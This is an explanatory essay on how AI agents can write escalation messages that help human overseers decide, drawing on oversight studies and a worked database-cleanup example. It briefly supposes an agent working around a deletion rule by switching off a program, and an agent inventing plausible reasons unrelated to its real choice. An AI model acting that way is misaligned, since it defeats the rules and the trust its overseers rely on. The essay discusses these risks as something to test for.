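Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to shape Claude's values and behaviour during training. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should express disagreement by raising concerns in the conversation, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a person a question without stopping all its work, and should be especially careful just before a destructive action.

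In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes the constitution's rule on partial help. If Claude does only part of a task, or does it less well than it could, it should say so and not imply that the result is its best. It may keep its reasons to itself but has to be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

Letting Claude withhold its reasons makes sense when it suspects that a user wants to cause harm, because an explanation might help the user get around the refusal. It works badly in an ordinary escalation, because an engineer who learns only that the agent won't delete `orders_archive` can't tell whether the agent found a program that uses the table or misread the request.

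In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct about keeping humans in control, which it intends to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose a company forbids its agents to delete database tables that are in use, and an agent could finish a cleanup by first switching off the program that reads a table. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent should leave the table alone and report that the cleanup is incomplete.

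An agent will follow such a rule more reliably if its developers don't penalise it in training for reporting an honest failure. Neither document is evidence of how models behave.

### What overseers need in order to answer

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most of them started regrading every answer by hand, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant blamed the layout, saying it looked like an ordinary grading task and brought back old habits.

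The participants then designed interfaces. They wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones, and two groups deliberately left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer. Three groups wanted to see how confident the AI was. One participant would have started with the least certain cases, "where they need me most".

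An escalation message can meet the first of these wishes by naming the one decision that is the engineer's to make. Confidence scores may be less useful, since the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind still reached wrong verdicts when they had them.

The other study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and did not know exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and the opposite in another. Above all, the tutors couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

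After two months the researchers changed the interface. Seven of the eight tutors valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page for sharing interesting cases gave them a sense of community. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments. Afterwards, all but one tutor felt more competent at the task. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, because most of the comments had no visible effect.

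The study had no comparison group and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, but it still gives a reason for agents to report back on what happened after they got an answer. An engineer who answers a question about `orders_archive` and never hears the result can't learn whether the answer was right, and may put less effort into the next one.

### What would change the advice

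An escalation message can describe the action, the evidence and the options and still leave the engineer unsure which facts matter. As a remedy, *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes attaching a reversal condition to every important choice in delegated work. This condition states what would have made the choice go the other way, in a form that a third party can test. For `orders_archive`, the agent might advise keeping the table and add that it would advise deletion if the invoicing team had retired the job that reads it.

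Lumbroso calls an approval a rubber stamp if it would have been given whatever the request contained. Someone reading the record later can't tell a rubber stamp from a real decision unless the record shows what would have led to a different answer. Lumbroso therefore recommends recording the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, the level of confidence in it and what would reverse it. Reports of finished work should also state what the agent did not verify.

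In criminal sentencing in Virginia, for example, judges saw a risk tool's advice as a ticked box that recommended alternative punishment. They could follow or ignore it without giving a reason, as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. In 2024 Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern appeared only in the statistics, because judges didn't have to explain their choice in individual cases. Lumbroso accepts that this doesn't prove written reasons would have narrowed the gap, and that people can invent reasons for a decision they have already made.

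Reversal conditions are particularly useful to an overseer who knows something the agent doesn't. An engineer who knows that the head of finance has authorised a deletion can see from the condition whether this changes the agent's advice. The condition may also make the engineer less afraid of blame for going against the advice, because the engineer can record that the condition was met.

Such conditions are easy to write badly. For example, "If this is wrong, the invoicing team will lose its records" describes the harm a mistake would cause but not what would reveal the mistake. Lumbroso checked ten conditions from real work, and all ten had this fault.

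An agent can also make up a plausible condition that had nothing to do with its choice. To test for this, Lumbroso proposes having someone who took no part in the work read only the record and predict how the agent would choose if one fact were different. Without seeing the record, the same model would then get the original task twice, once unchanged and once with the new fact.

If the agent still advises keeping `orders_archive` after learning that the team has retired the job, the condition it stated may be false. If its advice changes when only the engineer's name is different, it may be relying on something it didn't disclose. Either result could also come from random variation, so the test needs repeated runs.

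Nobody has run this test yet. Lumbroso's position paper draws on one person's projects and does not compare overseers who see reversal conditions with overseers who don't. A stated condition at least gives the engineer something specific to check. Lumbroso cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In the same experiments, checkable sources and visible inconsistencies helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

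### Two messages about the database

In the first case, the agent reaches `orders_archive` in its cleanup at three in the afternoon. The invoicing program won't use the table until two in the morning, so the engineer has hours to decide. The left-hand column shows the agent's message in order.

| Line | Why the agent includes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed today: keep or delete `orders_archive`? | It tells the engineer what to decide, so they don't redo the whole cleanup. | AI oversight: the grading workshops |
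| On hold: `DROP TABLE orders_archive`. The rest of the cleanup is continuing. | Software copies the command, so the engineer doesn't have to trust the agent's description. | AI oversight: OpenAI's disclosure, a single incident |
| Last read: 02:00 today, by `invoice_job_old`. Last backup: nine days ago. | The engineer can judge the facts before seeing any advice. | AI oversight: fact-checkers who saw quotes without a verdict |
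| Not checked: whether anyone still uses what this job produces. | The engineer won't mistake a gap in the search for good news. | Clinics: mammogram readers who saw no marks |
| You can keep the table, rename it for a week, back it up and delete it, or delete it now. | The engineer can choose a middle course. | Clinics: physicians who adjusted poor advice on sepsis |
| *Shown after a first choice:* Advice: keep the table for now. | The engineer thinks before reading the advice. | Clinics: blood-bank critics. Also an experiment on AI advice about meals |
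| If the invoicing team has retired the job, back up the table and delete it. | It names the fact that would reverse the advice, and who knows it. | Untested |
| If nobody answers, the table stays. | Silence should not authorise an irreversible action. | Untested |
| You will get a note when the matter is settled. | The engineer learns what their answer achieved. | AI oversight: the tutors |

The second case is urgent. At 14:19 the agent notices that a program called `sync_orders` is overwriting customers' orders. The company loses more orders every minute, and the agent needs permission to pause the program.

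| Line | Why the agent includes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended: pause `sync_orders` now. | The engineer has no time to turn a description into a plan. | Clinics: decisions about injured children. Also aviation |
| It has overwritten 340 orders since 14:02, about 20 a minute. | Specific facts show why the matter is urgent. | Clinics: advice that used more of the patient's own data |
| Pausing delays new orders. You can restart the program at any time. | A recommendation is safer when following it wrongly does little harm. | Aviation: the icing experiment and TCAS |
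| Not checked: whether this is a planned repair. If it is, don't pause it. | It gives the engineer one thing to rule out, and the condition that reverses the advice. | Clinics for the gap in the checks. The reversal condition is untested |
| If nobody answers by 14:21, this goes to the on-call engineer. | Two minutes of silence already cost about 40 orders. | Untested |

In the urgent message, the agent asks the engineer to approve its own proposal, and that kind of advice deserves the least trust. Software should therefore supply the count of overwritten orders, and an independent monitor should confirm it if this takes only seconds. The company could also authorize agents in advance to pause a program that is damaging live data and report it afterwards.

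No experiment has tested either message as a whole. The lines based on AI oversight research rest partly on very small studies, and the lines based on clinical research rest on the assumption that engineers respond to a message about an agent's command much as clinicians respond to advice about a patient. A company could test the messages by planting commands and giving some engineers the full message and others a version with one line missing. The reversal condition would be a good line to test first, since it is only one sentence and nobody yet knows whether it helps.
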